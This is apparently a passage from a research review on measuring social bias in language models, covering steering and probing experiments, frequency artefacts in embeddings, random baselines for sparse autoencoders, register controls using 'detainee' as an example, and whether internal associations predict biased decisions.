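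Their explanation is that safeguards against racial bias operate only when the model represents the words as being about race. To test this, they took hidden states from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them into the implicit prompts. Biased answers in the 8B model fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Inserting the states in early layers worked best, and inserting them after layer 18 had little or no effect. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that treated the words as racial terms reduced biased answers further, to 42.4%. Fine-tuning also reduced explicit bias, but when the researchers retrained all layers, the model failed to give a clear answer 16.8% of the time.

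A less worrying explanation for some of this is that the test may mostly have measured what the model associates with the colour black, which English links with guilt and misfortune, and which is also the colour of many guns. When the prompts made clear that "black" and "white" were colours, the 70B model scored 93.6%, almost the same as without that clue. With racially typical names it scored 38.5%. If the explanation is right, making the model read the words as races would lower the score even if it had no safeguards. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. The answers are biased by that standard, but the score may be partly an artefact if it is taken as evidence of what the model associates with Black people.

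If the safeguards depend on recognising a group, they may not work well for people in institutions, though no study has tested this. Words such as "resident", "client" and "subject" have everyday meanings that hide the person's situation. "Detainee" is clear enough, but it refers to a legal status, and developers may not have trained the model to treat that with the same care as race or gender.

### Holding a representation and applying it wrongly

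Sun and colleagues reduced bias by making race more prominent in the model, while Ahsan and Wallace tried to reduce it by removing race. The two approaches are easier to reconcile if, as Hu, Li and Gao (2026) argue in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, a model's knowledge about race is not harmful in itself, and bias arises when the model applies this knowledge inappropriately.

The study used Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and part of its material was sentences from hospital notes that either state a patient's race or only hint at it, such as by mentioning an interpreter. The researchers used a probe to find *neurons*, individual units in the MLP layers, whose output pointed in the direction of a particular racial group. Some of these neurons corresponded to plain labels or countries, and others to harmful associations. The nearest words to one neuron in Qwen included "racist", "Harlem"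 and "segregation".

The models then had to infer race from indirect hints alone. Llama classified 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. Many of the white patients in these notes spoke Russian, so mentions of an unfamiliar language may have caused the errors. Hu and colleagues reversed the output of neurons linked to the wrong answer and amplified it fivefold. This corrected all of Qwen's predictions on misclassified sentences, about 80% of Llama's and 75% of Mistral's.

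Neurons linked to explicit racial labels had more influence than those linked to languages and countries. In Llama, this was true even though the neurons for indirect signs of Asian identity were more active, so a highly active neuron is not necessarily influential.

The distinction between holding a representation and misapplying it is useful, but this experiment only partly tests it. The researchers asked the models to infer race, so it was appropriate for the models to use racial knowledge, and they failed only because their answers were inaccurate. A stricter test would use a task in which race should make no difference. The correction rates also come only from sentences the models had got wrong. Suppressing the neurons for "Asian" will naturally help when the wrong answer was "Asian", but it might also spoil correct answers about Asian patients.

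A model needs the link between "detainee" and "custody" to summarise a court ruling properly. It would misapply that link if it recommended extra supervision when a former detainee asked for help with a job application. It is better to stop the link from affecting the job application task than to delete it.

### When an intervention misleads

Steering can push a model into states that it never reaches on its own. In the mortgage experiment, the average racial difference was about 1% of the size of a hidden state, so adding it 40 times changed the state by about 40% of its size, which is more than any applicant's name could do. A denial under those conditions shows that the direction is connected to the decision, but not that the model would deny a loan for this reason in normal use.

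Changing a model's internal states sometimes does obvious damage. When Tripathy and Buckmann steered Llama 3.1 8B at its sensitive layers, the combined probability of the only two permitted answers fell below 50%. When Hu and colleagues raised their amplification factor from 5 to 20, Qwen gave no usable answer in 63% of cases. Less severe distortion is harder to detect, because a model can write fluent text from a hidden state that no real document would produce. Ahsan and Wallace's perplexity check would catch garbled text, but not a fluent answer that the model would never otherwise give.

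Choosing where to intervene is also hard. Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of three models to distinguish stereotyped answers from correct ones. The probes worked best in the middle layers. Using a fast approximation to patching, the researchers found that hidden states influenced the answer most in the last layer, which was 36% to 53% of the model's depth beyond the layer where the probes worked best. Some gap is unsurprising, since the model computes its answer directly from the last layer. But the gap means that a researcher who steers at the layer where a probe is most accurate may be choosing the wrong layer.

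The same study comes closest to covering psychiatric patients. The latents it links to disability include eight for schizophrenia and psychosis and 14 for depression, anxiety and mental health. Tumurchuluun and colleagues removed latents one at a time and measured stereotyping on a separate test. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing disability latents increased stereotyping by an average of 0.280 with one set of SAEs and had an average effect of about zero with another. In Gemma 2 9B, removing them reduced stereotyping by 0.090.

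One likely reason for the difference within Llama is that the first set of SAEs uses about 50 latents for each token and the second uses nearly 11,000, so removing one latent changes much more in the first set. The two sets were also trained on different data. In either case, a finding that a latent for psychosis "causes" stereotyping could depend on which SAE the researcher used.

Smaller and more natural changes would avoid some of these problems. A researcher could record how active a latent becomes in real case files and steer only within that range. When swapping "detainee" and "applicant", the researcher should keep the copied state at its original strength, even if the effect is then small. Pushing the state the same distance in random directions would show how much the answer changes when the direction has no particular meaning.

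## Telling a bias from an artefact of frequency, register or method

A false finding of bias can persist after careful checking. In their study of tweets, van Loon and colleagues averaged five rounds of training for each metropolitan area, but the resulting score was still misleading until they accounted for how often Black names appeared. The table shows how each set of controls changed the coefficients for all five outcomes.

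| Controls | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23* | 0.23* | −0.19* | −0.23* | −0.19* |
| Poverty, education, population and region | 0.22* | 0.14* | −0.10* | −0.18* | −0.12* |
| Black share of population only | 0.12* | 0.16* | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Black share of names only | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

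No coefficient in the last row is significant. The segregation coefficient, though, is −0.12 in three rows, and only its significance changes. Van Loon and colleagues conclude that name frequency explains all the correlations, but the segregation figures don't support a conclusion that strong.

The choice of respondents may explain why some of the signs differ, though the study does not test this. The two bias measures are averages over everyone who took an online test, whereas the measures of resentment and affirmative action used white respondents only. If Black respondents show less anti-Black bias, the averages for everyone will be lower where more Black people live. Those are also the places where Black names are common and the tweets look least biased.

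### Why rare words end up near negative ones

Van Loon and colleagues attribute the drift to two known facts. People use positive words more often than negative ones, and word embeddings reflect how common a word is as well as what it means. A rare name therefore tends to end up near other rare words, which are more often negative, whatever the text says about people with that name.

In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022), Valentini, Sosa and colleagues isolated the effect of frequency by randomly shuffling all the words of English Wikipedia. Every word kept its frequency but lost its usual neighbours, so no two words should have had any special association. The researchers trained word vectors on the shuffled text with three methods and 78 combinations of settings, and in every case the similarity of two words depended on how common they were. Frequent words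 all had much the same broad mixture of neighbours, so their vectors were similar, while rare words had only a few random neighbours and more scattered vectors.

Another experiment in the same paper shows how much this can distort a bias score. "He" occurs about 11.8 million times in Wikipedia and "she" about 3.5 million. The researchers deleted random sentences containing "he" until only a million uses were left, then 100,000, then 10,000. Random deletion does not change which words tend to appear near "he", so the gender scores of other words should have stayed roughly the same.

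The measured gender of words changed a great deal with the relative frequency of "he" and "she". With GloVe vectors, frequent words moved towards whichever pronoun was more frequent, and infrequent words moved towards the other one. Once "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" looked more female than "hostess", and "lioness" could look more male than "wrestler". With FastText, another method, every group of words came out female on average. Comparisons of "African" with "European" and "rich" with "poor" gave similar results. A comparison of "detainee" with a much more common word would have the same weakness.

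The distortion seems to come from the vectors and not from the counts behind them. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, compared vector scores with a score based on PMI:

> bias = PMI(word, female words) − PMI(word, male words) = log [ P(word | female words) / P(word | male words) ]

The word's own frequency cancels out of this score. In shuffled text, the score showed no clear dependence on frequency, though it leaned slightly male throughout. It is noisier for rarer words, and it misses indirect associations, such as those between words that share neighbours but never appear together.

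These experiments used fixed word embeddings, but there is some evidence of a frequency effect in models that use context too. *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2021) studied 3,757 American first names. In BERT, the rarer a minority group's first name was in the training text, the less pleasant its associations tended to be (a rank correlation of 0.49). Gender stereotypes, however, were stronger for common female names than for rare ones. The study did not alter the names' frequencies, so rare and common names may also differ in what people write about those who have them. An erratum by Wolfe (2022) withdrew a separate result about how much the model's layers change the representation of a rare name, because a coding error had produced it.

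A model may also simply not know a rare word. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested whether seven language models matched words to names along stereotyped ethnic lines. Straattaal is a variety of Dutch that speakers from several ethnic backgrounds share. When the researchers counted only the Straattaal words a model could paraphrase correctly, the bias score (maximum 1) fell by about 0.08, but the stereotyped pattern remained.

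Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues (2022) are less wary of these scores. In *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, they reviewed the research for social psychologists and judged that embeddings give valid and reliable estimates of bias, partly because the scores change along with real-world discrimination. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the tweet scores also tracked real attitudes, and name frequency accounted for most of the match. But this problem only affects comparisons between words of unequal frequency, so it does not discredit every study that uses embeddings.

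### What untrained and random baselines show about newer tools

Researchers who look inside large language models now use probes and sparse autoencoders more than word embeddings, but these tools can also produce false findings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to track the people's emotions. The paper describes a similar test on a version of BERT with random weights. A probe trained on the model's hidden states could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance.

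A likely reason is that a network with random weights still passes on information about which words went in. "Awful" and "delightful" produce different hidden states, and the probe learns to tell them apart. A probe could detect "detainee" in an untrained model in the same way, so its accuracy in a trained model is informative only if it is clearly higher than in an untrained one.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found the same weakness in SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model then described what each latent responded to, and the researchers tested how well the descriptions predicted where the latent was active. In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores for trained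 and random models were similar.

However, latents in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts, while those in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. The study therefore undermines the inference that a model has learned a concept because one of its latents has a clear description, but it does not show that latents in trained models are meaningless. A latent labelled "detention" might respond only to the word "detainee". A researcher could check this with passages that describe someone as locked up without using "detainee" or similar words.

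Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They fixed the decoder's directions at random values in one version and the encoder in another. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. On the automated interpretability test, the random baseline scored 0.87 and the fully trained SAE 0.90. The table shows three other measures for one type of SAE in Gemma 2 2B.

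| SAE | Variation in hidden states it can rebuild | Accuracy of the best single latent at detecting a concept | Success at editing one fact without disturbing others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 72.1% | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 65.9% | 0.73 |
| Fixed random decoder | 57.0% | 69.2% | 0.55 |
| Fixed random encoder | 47.5% | 63.8% | 0.64 |

No single baseline performed comparably to the trained SAE on every measure. The fixed random decoder did nearly as well at detecting concepts but much worse at editing facts. The soft-frozen decoder was the strongest baseline overall, but also the least random. A direction of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component of length 0.6, so training can still shape it considerably. Across several models and types of SAE, the trained version was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons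 on detecting concepts and 20 of 30 on editing. Korznikov and colleagues present the work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

In another experiment in the paper, the researchers built artificial hidden states from 3,200 known features, some far more frequent than others. Three of the four types of SAE found only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most frequent, but still reconstructed about 71% of the variation. If real models behave the same way, an SAE is more likely to have a latent for "woman" than for "asylum seeker". The absence of a latent for a rarely mentioned group would then be poor evidence that the model has no concept of that group.

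A well-known success in removing bias also needed less than it first seemed to. In 2024, Marks and colleagues introduced SHIFT, a method that removes unwanted cues from a classifier by deleting SAE latents. They trained a probe to tell nurses from professors by their biographies, using a sample in which gender perfectly matched profession. On biographies where gender and profession were unrelated, the probe was right only 63% of the time. Deleting 55 latents they had judged irrelevant to profession raised its accuracy to 88.5%. Some further training raised it to 93%, as good as a probe trained on balanced data.

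Critics later repeated the experiment but deleted only ten of those latents, all from the point just after the model converts tokens into vectors, before it combines any words. Accuracy was 85.6%. The critics also deleted pronouns and titles from the biographies and trained a new probe without an SAE. That reached 93.7% in an early layer, but only 86.5% in the layer the original study used.

The method may still work on harder problems, but this task could not test that, because spotting "she" and "Mrs" was enough to solve it. A test for detention would be just as easy if every case file contained the word "detainee". It would be harder if the files only implied detention, with phrases such as "pending removal".

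Researchers have since turned SHIFT into a standard benchmark for comparing SAEs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that the benchmark score can fall as an SAE trains. At the usual setting, this happened for two of the four SAEs in one comparison. The fall seems more likely to reflect a fault in the benchmark than SAEs getting worse with training.

These results apply more to labels and scores than to experiments that change a model's answers, such as strengthening the latent for Black identity in hospital records. Those experiments need a different baseline, the effect of changing random latents or directions.

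### Four checks on the measurement

A researcher who finds that "detainee" lies close to "threat" can rule out simpler artefacts before examining register. The easiest check is to match word frequency, and it comes first because it determines which words are worth comparing. "Resident" is probably much more common than "detainee" in real text, so a rarer word such as "lodger" may be a better partner. If the training data is secret, the researcher can use word counts from a similar open collection, as Wolfe and Caliskan did. The words should also split into a similar number of tokens, since models tend to break rare words into pieces. Researchers who train their own models can instead repeat some documents until both words are equally common, one of the remedies Valentini's team suggests.

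Word lists need to be closely matched in frequency. *A historical evaluation of the disease avoidance theory of xenophobia* found that the names of native groups lay closer to words of disgust than the names of non-native groups did. It argues that frequency cannot explain the difference, because the two sets of names had statistically similar frequencies. This check is sensible, but with short lists, even a large difference in frequency may not be statistically significant, so reporting the frequencies themselves would be more informative.

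A result can also depend on which words are in the lists. If it disappears when the researcher leaves out "removal", it may reflect that word more than danger or bureaucracy. The choice of word for the group matters too, since "detainee" might give different results from "prisoner" or "internee". Choosing the lists in advance reduces the risk of reporting a chance finding. Ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive, so a researcher who tries ten lists and reports the most striking result may have found nothing. The chance is lower if the lists overlap, but the problem remains.

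After that, the researcher should repeat the measurement with different random seeds. Results can vary by chance because of the model, as the wide spread of bias scores across identical training runs showed, but also because of the measuring tool. Chanin scored one unchanged SAE five times on the benchmark derived from SHIFT. The average on the usual setting was 0.174, and he calculated that a gap of less than about 0.03 between two single runs would not be reliable. When he trained four similar SAEs from three seeds each, a different SAE scored best on that setting with each seed. Few researchers can retrain a large language model, but they can retrain their probes and SAEs and compare several existing models.

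The researcher then tests whether the direction for "detainee" has a larger effect than random directions. This means measuring or steering with the real direction and with at least 20 random ones of the same length. With 20 random directions, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05, if the real one has a larger effect than all of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that 20 is the smallest number that can give a p-value below 0.05, and that such tests need no retraining.

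Random directions can be too weak a comparison if the researcher draws them evenly from the whole space. Hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, so a direction drawn this way may affect the model very little. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests, a fixed random decoder rebuilt 43% of the variation when its directions came evenly from the whole space and 57% when they followed the pattern of real hidden states. For "detainee" and "resident", a stricter comparison would use the differences between other pairs of nouns, such as "plumber" and "cousin", scaled to the same length.

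Some associations hold up under such checks. In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) found that abstract words such as "justify" tend to have more male associations than concrete ones. They measured gender associations in 12 language models and compared them with human ratings of how concrete each word was. For single words, the correlation between concreteness and male association averaged −0.085, and controlling for word frequency left it almost unchanged at −0.091. The pattern also held within each fifth of the frequency range, after the researchers removed gendered words and words for people, and within 33 of 35 areas of meaning. One of the 12 models showed a slight correlation in the opposite direction.

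Phrases gave a more typical result. Their correlation was −0.252 before controls, and the frequency, length and grammar of the words in each phrase accounted for about half of it. Reporting only the initial figure would therefore overstate the association, while saying that frequency "explained" it would ignore the remaining half. These controls cover the properties of words but not the documents they come from. Abstract words are common in legal and academic prose, which may also mention men more often, so a register effect is still possible.

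### Crossing group with register

None of the four checks would detect a register effect, because it is a real pattern in the text. A researcher can separate it from an association with the group by putting both groups into both kinds of document. The sentences here are invented.

| | Case file | Personal account |
|---|---|---|
| "detainee" | "The detainee was transferred to Unit C at 14:10." | "I watched them take the detainee over to Unit C after lunch." |
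| "resident" | "The resident was transferred to Unit C at 14:10." | "I watched them take the resident over to Unit C after lunch." |

Each sentence needs a few lines before it that establish the kind of document. Most large language models process text from left to right, so the hidden state for "detainee" depends only on what comes before it. Without those lines, only "The" would precede the word in the case file, and the register could hardly affect the result. Wolfe and Caliskan used a similar method for names. They replaced "Taylor" with every other name in 1,000 Reddit sentences, so that context could not explain any difference between the names.

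The researcher then scores how much closer each group word lies to words about danger than to neutral ones, and averages the scores over several hundred sets of sentences. Suppose the averages are as follows.

| | Case file | Personal account | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "detainee" | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| "resident" | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.15 | |

The *group effect* is the difference between the row averages, 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15. It shows how much closer "detainee" is to danger than the other word when both appear in the same kinds of document. The *register effect* is the difference between the column averages, 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25. It shows how much closer the two words are to danger, on average, in case files, whoever the files are about.

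The *interaction* measures whether the gap between the groups depends on the type of document. The gap is 0.20 in case files and 0.10 in personal accounts, so the interaction is 0.10. In this example, official style adds a general impression of risk and also widens the difference between detainees and residents, as we would expect if depersonalised writing brings out a stereotype about one group in particular.

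It is best to look at the interaction before the group effect, because an average can hide opposite results. If "detainee" scored 0.50 in case files and 0.10 in personal accounts, while "resident" scored 0.30 in both, the group effect would be zero, even though the model would associate detainees with danger in case files and with safety in personal accounts.

Whether an interaction appears can also depend on the scale. Suppose the probability that a model's next word is "threat" is 4% for detainees and 2% for residents in case files, and 0.4% and 0.2% in personal accounts. In percentage points, the gap is ten times as large in case files. But the probability for detainees is double that for residents in both settings, so log-probabilities would show no interaction. Either scale is valid, but the researcher should choose one before seeing the results.

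Interactions are also harder to detect than group effects. With equal numbers of independent sentences in each cell, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the group effect, so detecting an interaction takes about four times as many sentences as detecting a group effect of the same size.

The group effect in this design does not by itself prove a stereotype. The test controls the register of the sentence but not the documents in which the model learned the word. If "detainee" came mostly from case files in training, it may keep its official associations even in a personal account. A third word, such as "applicant", can help separate the two explanations if it is about as frequent as "detainee" and just as concentrated in official text. If "applicant" scored almost as high as "detainee" in both columns, the official history of the words would explain most of the group effect.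 If it scored more like "resident", something specific to detainees would be the better explanation.

Frequency can also distort comparisons within the table. In the earlier invented figures, the two words are equally common overall, but the training data would contain nine times as many examples of "detainee" in official text as in ordinary text, and the reverse for "resident". Results for the rare combinations are therefore the least reliable, and a model might treat "detainee" in a personal account as odd only because it was trained on few such examples.

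### Whether controlling for register removes the bias itself

A serious objection to this whole approach is that a researcher who controls for register may remove the bias they set out to measure, then report that little remains. Institutions decide to hold people, number them and keep files on them, and few of those people get to publish their own accounts. The documents that mention detainees are therefore part of how society treats detainees. A pay comparison that controls for job title has the same problem, because it hides any exclusion from the better jobs.

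The objection is much weaker against controls for word frequency. Shuffled text contains no associations between words, so a score that still shows some is wrong. Rarity may well be a sign of neglect, but a vector score measures it badly, because the direction of the distortion depends on the method and the words. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues call the gap in frequency between male and female words "a type of bias in itself" and recommend measuring it separately by counting.

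Bias is harder to tell from artefact in the tweet study. The Black share of the population explained more than half of the variation in the Black share of names. Controlling for names therefore also removes much of the difference between areas with large and small Black populations, and some of that difference could reflect real local attitudes. The coefficient for implicit bias was 0.12 when controlling for population alone and 0.06 when controlling for names. With only 214 areas, that gap is too small to show whether the effect is bias or artefact. The shuffling experiments are stronger evidence of an artefact because they remove every real association and leave only frequency.

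The objection about register is valid because the controlled figure is incomplete. The best reply is to report the pooled figure as well, since both can be calculated from the same table. In the invented example, "detainee" appears in case files 90% of the time, so its overall score is 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.47. "Resident" appears in case files 10% of the time and has an overall score of 0.12. The pooled gap is therefore 0.35, more than twice the controlled group effect of 0.15.

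The remaining 0.20 comes from the difference in where the two words appear. It equals the register effect of 0.25 multiplied by 0.8, the difference between 90% and 10%. Reporting only the pooled gap would suggest that writers treat detainees far worse than residents in comparable documents, while the group effect alone would leave out more than half of the association a model could pick up from the whole collection. The earlier word counts for "detainee" and "processed" split the same way.

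The remedy also depends on the source of the gap. If most of the pooled gap comes from the mix of documents, a developer could reduce it by adding other kinds of text that use the word. If half of all mentions of "detainee" came from personal accounts and the four scores stayed the same, the pooled gap would fall from 0.35 to 0.23, but the group effect would still be 0.15. Reducing the group effect would require changing what the documents say about detainees, or how the model uses what it has learned from them. Adding more case files with the same content would not help, even if the developer carefully balanced the groups.

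Reporting two figures lets people quote whichever suits them. An agency might prefer 0.15 and its critics 0.35. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a common error in which researchers measure one quantity and make a claim about another, and both sides could make it. The pooled gap supports a claim about everything a model could learn from a collection, and the group effect supports a claim about how a model represents two groups in the same kind of document. Each figure needs a description of the documents, because dividing "case files" more finely into detention reviews, medical notes and so on would change both the group effect and the part due to register.

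Sometimes only the pooled figure is available. "Detainee" appears in news reports and memoirs, but some labels appear almost entirely in official documents. A model would have too few examples of such a label from other sources to fill the other half of the table, and no statistical adjustment can supply them. The researcher could still compare the label with others in the same documents, but could not estimate how the model would represent those people if other writers had described them.

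## Whether internal associations predict harm, and when they count as bias

An association can pass every check for artefacts and still affect no one. Suppose "detainee" lies closer to "threat" than an equally common official word does, in every kind of document. The model might still write and decide the same things about detainees as about other people. Studies have reached conflicting conclusions about how well such measurements predict biased behaviour, and researchers disagree about whether an association with no visible effects counts as bias.

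### The early finding of no reliable link

Many researchers who removed bias from word embeddings assumed that this would make systems built on those embeddings fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues knew of no study that had confirmed this, so they tested it on hundreds of models in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020).

They trained embeddings in English and Spanish, then made each set more or less biased, either by deleting training sentences that fitted or broke a stereotype or by moving the word vectors directly. For each version, they calculated a WEAT score and built a system that used the embeddings. Some systems detected hate speech. Others did *coreference resolution*, which means working out whom a word such as "she" refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", a biased system might link "she" to the nurse.

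WEAT scores had no consistent relationship with bias in these systems across tasks and languages. The two had a moderate positive correlation for English coreference with word2vec, but not with fastText. For English hate speech, the correlation with one measure of bias was positive when the researchers had edited the vectors and negative when they had edited the text.

The Spanish experiments included bias against migrants, the closest group to asylum seekers in this research, and found no overall trend there either. But the association test used personal names that people rank as upper or lower class, on the grounds that class correlates closely with being a migrant, whereas the hate speech detector dealt with comments aimed at migrants. The names were also rare in tweets. The result is therefore little evidence of whether a link between "migrant" and hostile words would predict how a system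 handles text about migrants.

In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) found the same problem in the English tests. One WEAT test measures whether embeddings link men with maths and women with the arts, while the coreference test is about doctors and secretaries. They repeated the experiment with words taken from the data used to test each system, so that both measurements concerned the same bias. The correlations were then moderate to high for some measures of bias in the systems and weak or absent for others. Mismatched words therefore seem to explain only part of the original result.

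When internal bias and output bias are measured on the same sentences, the two measurements can agree because of quirks in those sentences, and such agreement won't carry over to new ones. In one earlier study, an internal measure of gender bias correlated strongly with output bias when both came from the same dataset. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated the test with the internal measure taken from a different set of sentences, and that measure explained only 2.5% of the variation in output bias.

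Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advised developers to test applications directly, but still recommended WEAT for studying bias in human writing. By that standard, an association score could accurately describe how an agency writes about detainees even if it predicts little about a system trained on the agency's files.

### Newer studies of large language models

*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) found a much closer match. The researchers tested four models on 3,160 coreference sentences, each with two occupations and a pronoun. They first checked which occupation each model gave the higher probability when continuing the text, then asked the same question as a multiple-choice prompt. For each of 40 occupations, they calculated how much more often the model chose it under each method when the pronoun was male than when it was female. The two sets of scores correlated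 at 0.94 or higher in every model. On a separate question-answering test, the lowest correlation in any model was 0.99 for socioeconomic status, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality.

A high correlation here means that the pattern of bias persisted across occupations, though its size could still change. In Llama 3 70B, average bias fell from 22.0% to 11.2% when the prompt included a few solved examples. In Llama 3 8B, prompting reduced bias from 27.7% to 5.6% when the grammar made clear whom the pronoun referred to, but barely changed it when the sentence was ambiguous (46.0% to 45.9%). Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B showed the same contrast less strongly. In these three models, the stereotype had the most influence when the sentence was ambiguous.

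A correlation cannot show that an association causes biased behaviour, so Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, tried changing the association. They gave three small models questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. Their retraining method makes the stereotyped answer less probable and the other more probable. It also penalises any gap between the two probabilities, because an ordinary unlearning method had pushed two of the models into the opposite stereotype. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gap fell from 0.56 to 0.06.

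The researchers then trained the original and altered models to make predictions about people from census and credit data, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000. They tested three models on three datasets, using three measures of inequality between men and women. Inequality was smaller after the unlearning in 23 of the 27 comparisons. In another version, they gave each model's internal vectors to a simple classifier without training the model any further, and inequality fell in 24 of 27 comparisons.

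Most of the improvements were small. Llama's stereotype gap fell by almost 90%, but the difference in its error rates between men and women on the income data fell by only 7%, from 0.300 to 0.280. On the German credit data, Llama became more unequal on two of the three measures. Both datasets contain gender gaps, which a model can learn regardless of its earlier associations with women. The researchers compared each altered model with its original, not with a copy retrained on unrelated text, so some of the change could come from the retraining itself. Even so, this is fairly direct evidence that weakening an association can make later decisions a little more equal.

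*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) provides the clearest result in the other direction. The study tested eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on Chilean surnames, some of which signal high social status in Santiago. For each surname, the models divided 100 points among the kinds of university and school that a person with that name might have attended. Seven models gave significantly more points to high-status outcomes for elite surnames than for common ones. Because elite surnames are often rare, the study also included rare surnames with no status label, to check whether rarity explained the difference. All eight models gave more high-status points to the elite surnames than to these rare ones.

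The same models then scored invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. The candidates' records differed only in name. Five models gave candidates with elite and common surnames equivalent scores, within the study's preset margin of 0.1 standard deviations. The other three results were imprecise or borderline and showed no consistent advantage for the elite. Gemini gave elite surnames 62 more points for high status, but its scores for the two groups of candidates differed by 0.01 points.

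Across the eight models, the correlation between association and unequal scoring was 0.20, which was not significant. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.8, so the true relationship could be strong or absent. The scores were also nearly equal, which left little inequality for an association to predict. Gemini's result is more informative than the correlation because it shows that even a very strong association need not affect a decision.

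### Why the results differ

The studies differ in so many ways that their results conflict less than their titles suggest.

| Study | Association measured in | Behaviour measured in | Same items in both? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues | Fixed word embeddings | Coreference and hate speech systems | No | No reliable correlation |
| Katô and Miyao | Fixed word embeddings | Coreference and hate speech systems | Matched words | Moderate to high correlation in some cases, little or none in others |
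| Sivakumar and colleagues | Probabilities of continuations | Answers to prompts | Same sentences | At least 0.94 for gender |
| Jeliński and colleagues | Hidden states | Harmful or stereotyped text | No | Significant in 15 of 18 settings |
| Arzaghi and colleagues | Probabilities of "men" and "women" | Predictions from census and credit data | No | Less inequality in 23 of 27 comparisons |
| Abdullah X | Guesses about status | Scores for candidates | Same surnames, different tasks | 0.20, not significant |

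The type of model probably explains some of the difference. A system built on fixed embeddings has its own training, in which it can learn to rely on a stereotype in the vectors or to ignore it. In the prompting study, the same weights produced both measurements, so there was much less to make them differ. For each model, Jeliński and colleagues blended a version trained on harmful text with one trained on harmless text, in varying proportions, which presumably changed the hidden states and the outputs together. That makes a correlation likely, but it may be weaker among models that nobody has deliberately made harmful.

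The task seems to matter at least as much. Each candidate in the surname study came with four kinds of relevant evidence, so a surname could add little. The ambiguous coreference sentences contained no evidence. By the same reasoning, an association between detainees and danger would be most likely to matter when a file contains little information or when someone asks for a story about a detainee, and would matter less when a detailed record answers the question.

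The studies also use "intrinsic" and "latent" to mean different things. Among those in the table, only the two word-embedding studies and the one by Jeliński and colleagues measured associations in the vectors themselves. The surname study explicitly excludes internal representations, so what it calls a "latent association" is a model's answer to a question. Such answers can still be a useful substitute for internal measurements. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) collected more than 17.5 million responses from eight models about a vocabulary of 5,000 words. When the models had to choose which words were similar, their choices matched the similarities between hidden states much better than their free word associations did. For a study of "detainee", a forced choice would therefore probably be a better substitute than asking a model which words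 come to mind.

Jeliński and colleagues call their measure a proxy and point out that a difference in how two models represent a group is not in itself evidence of discrimination.

### A case from social care

Unlike the studies in the table, *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used written case notes. These were social workers' descriptions of older people's care needs, which a London local authority recorded between 2010 and 2020. Councils have begun using language models to summarise such notes.

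Llama 3 rewrote each description with the person's gender reversed. Rickman left out cases where this would change the situation, such as those involving domestic violence, and kept 617 pairs that matched sentence by sentence in length. Four models then summarised both versions at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. Google's Gemma showed the most differences between men and women, BART and T5, both from 2019, showed some, and Llama 3 showed no significant ones. Llama 3 had also prepared the texts, which may have made its summaries of the two versions more alike.

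| Term in Gemma's summaries | Uses for women | Uses for men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "Text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The overall difference in physical health terms was under 5%, but some individual summaries differed greatly. In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "health complications". Gemma also tended to describe women as managing "despite" their impairments.

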